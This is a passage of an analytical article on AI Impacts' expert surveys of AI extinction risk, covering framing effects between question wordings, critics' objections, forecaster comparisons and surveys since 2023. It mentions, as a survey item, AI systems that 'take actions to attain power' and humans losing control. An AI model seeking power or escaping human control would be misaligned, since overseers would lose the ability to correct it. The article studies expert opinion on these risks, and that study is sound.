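The noise explanation can be tested with the means and standard deviations that Grace and colleagues published, though the arithmetic here is not theirs. The test compares the gap between the two means with its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The standard error is √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For 2023 this is √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321), or about 1.2 points.

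| Control question minus general question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the means | 4.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Chance of a gap this large, in either direction, from noise alone | about 8% | about 0.7% |

In 2022, noise could reasonably explain the gap between the groups. The gap was smaller in 2023, but the groups were so much larger that chance would rarely produce it. Across both years, the odds against noise are roughly 600 to 1. The wording itself very probably raised the answers, a framing effect.

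This fits the representativeness heuristic but does not prove that it is the cause. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The group asked about the break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave higher probabilities than the group asked about the break alone, although its event was narrower. The invasion gave forecasters a way to imagine how the break might happen, and "human inability to control" AI may do the same for extinction. A deadline does not help people imagine a cause, and the 100-year version did get a lower mean than the general question, as a narrower question should.

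Another possibility is that some people took the loss of control as given, though this is only a conjecture. They would then have estimated only how likely a loss of control would be to cause a catastrophe. Suppose everyone thinks loss of control has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The correct answer to the control question is then 12%, but anyone who takes the loss of control as given will answer 30%. If two in five people did so, the mean would be 19.2%, close to the actual 19.4%. Everyone could still believe that the total risk of catastrophe from AI is only 16%.

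AI Impacts could test the two explanations by telling half of the respondents to allow for the chance that humans never lose control. That instruction should close the gap if misreading causes it, but most of the gap should remain if the story raises the estimates.

Whichever explanation is right, the two medians can't both be the considered opinion of the same group of researchers. People who got the general question may have answered too low because they didn't think of loss of control, or people who got the control question may have given a number they would have lowered after seeing the general one. The survey doesn't show which happened, and in its FAQ AI Impacts makes only the weaker claim that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more.

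### Objections to the wording

Grace considers the pairing of extinction with disempowerment a real limitation of the survey. The team chose the broader phrase to include futures in which some people survive but humanity has effectively ended. Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small share of the estimates, since several respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Grace also concedes that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

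Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and doesn't make clear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. The 100-year version of the question addresses the complaint about timing, but only for the quarter of respondents who received it.

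The complaint about mechanisms is harder to answer. The general question has to leave the mechanism open because it is meant to get a total for all causes. The control question names a cause, but only a very broad one. More detail would not necessarily help, since the puzzle above suggests that naming a cause can raise estimates when it should lower them. Grace and colleagues came closer to a mechanism elsewhere in the survey, when they asked how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. One trait was that they would "take actions to attain power", a central step in a well-known argument for extinction-level danger. It was the only trait that the median respondent rated below an even chance. This is consistent with a 10% risk of catastrophe, but it suggests that the typical respondent doubted an important part of that argument.

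Van Erven also called vague talk of extinction a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The 2023 questionnaire also covered other problems. About half of the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios. Of these, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% thought the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

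Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the outcomes question, but the control question makes no such assumption. There is also little sign that the assumption raised the estimates, since the outcomes question is the only one of the four that includes it and had the lowest mean.

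A milder version of Dietterich's complaint has more support. The outcomes question lists good results alongside bad ones, while the extinction questions mention only catastrophe. In 2023 the mean was 9% on the outcomes question and 16.2% on the general extinction question, although largely the same people answered both. Seeing good outcomes next to bad ones may have led respondents to give the bad ones lower probabilities. But in 2022 the two means were less than two percentage points apart, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

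### How much the guesses are worth

Dietterich also objects to the answers themselves. He suspects that most respondents do not analyze the risks carefully, and AI Impacts does not ask them to justify their numbers. He would rather see funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit properly.

Grace agrees with much of this. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the best response to the forecasts is often to urgently do more dedicated analysis of the issues, not to act on the exact numbers. Still, Grace argues that nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already guessing how large the benefits and harms will be. When there is no trustworthy model, Grace would often prefer the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

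The inconsistent answers about timing are a reason to be cautious about the answers on risk. Respondents in 2023 gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047, but an even chance that machines could do every human occupation only by 2116, though the two events are very nearly the same. The form of the question also mattered. HLMI came out 34 years away when Grace and colleagues named a year and asked for a probability, and 17 years away when they named a probability and asked for a year. The three-point difference between the control and general questions is small by comparison. Grace and colleagues do not claim that the respondents, though experts on AI, are especially skilled at forecasting.

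Skilled forecasters gave much lower numbers. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Some of the gap between these figures and AI Impacts' 10% comes from the question, which left out disempowerment and everything after 2100. But the AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians differ by a factor of about eight. This difference does not show which group is closer to the truth, because people who predict ordinary events well may not be good at judging an unprecedented one.

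### Estimates that fell almost a million-fold

Karger and colleagues also found a framing effect that would undermine the 10% far more than anything in AI Impacts' own data if it applied to AI researchers. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. One group first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates were nearly a million times lower. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

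One interpretation is that people who write "5%" only mean "very unlikely", because a percentage scale gives them no convenient way to express a tiny number. Grace doubts this for several reasons. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, and "50%" can hardly mean a tiny probability. Grace knows of only one observation of the effect, and even if other studies confirm it, the lower answers may not be more accurate.

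These are good arguments against the idea that people have a tiny number in mind and round it up badly. They are weaker against the possibility that most people have no number in mind until asked, and then build one from cues in the question. People would then tend towards answers like 5% and 10% on a percentage scale, and towards far smaller ones when the question mentions a lightning strike. Their answers would depend heavily on the format, even though nobody would be misreporting a belief.

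Grace's best evidence on this comes from respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI. If a few comparisons could sharply lower people's estimates, these respondents should have already come across some and lowered theirs. They gave somewhat higher numbers than the rest. However, worrying about AI may lead people to think about it more, so this comparison can't replace an experiment. AI Impacts could show the lightning example to a random half of its next sample. It would also need to vary the example and the "1 in X" format separately, because Karger and colleagues' group received both.

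### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published the results. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. The FAQ of 31 October 2025 still described them as coming soon. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large survey of experts. The latest published answers to the control question are therefore more than three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

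The University College London survey from the summer of 2024 is newer. Karanam, a member of the survey team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the results suggest researchers are not concerned. But the team did not ask for a probability, so the results can't confirm or replace the 10% figure.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, Digital Journal, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in an autumn 2026 survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The nearest equivalent in AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then,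 but the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, because a researcher might want one over a 2% risk, a 50% risk, or dangers unrelated to losing control of AI.
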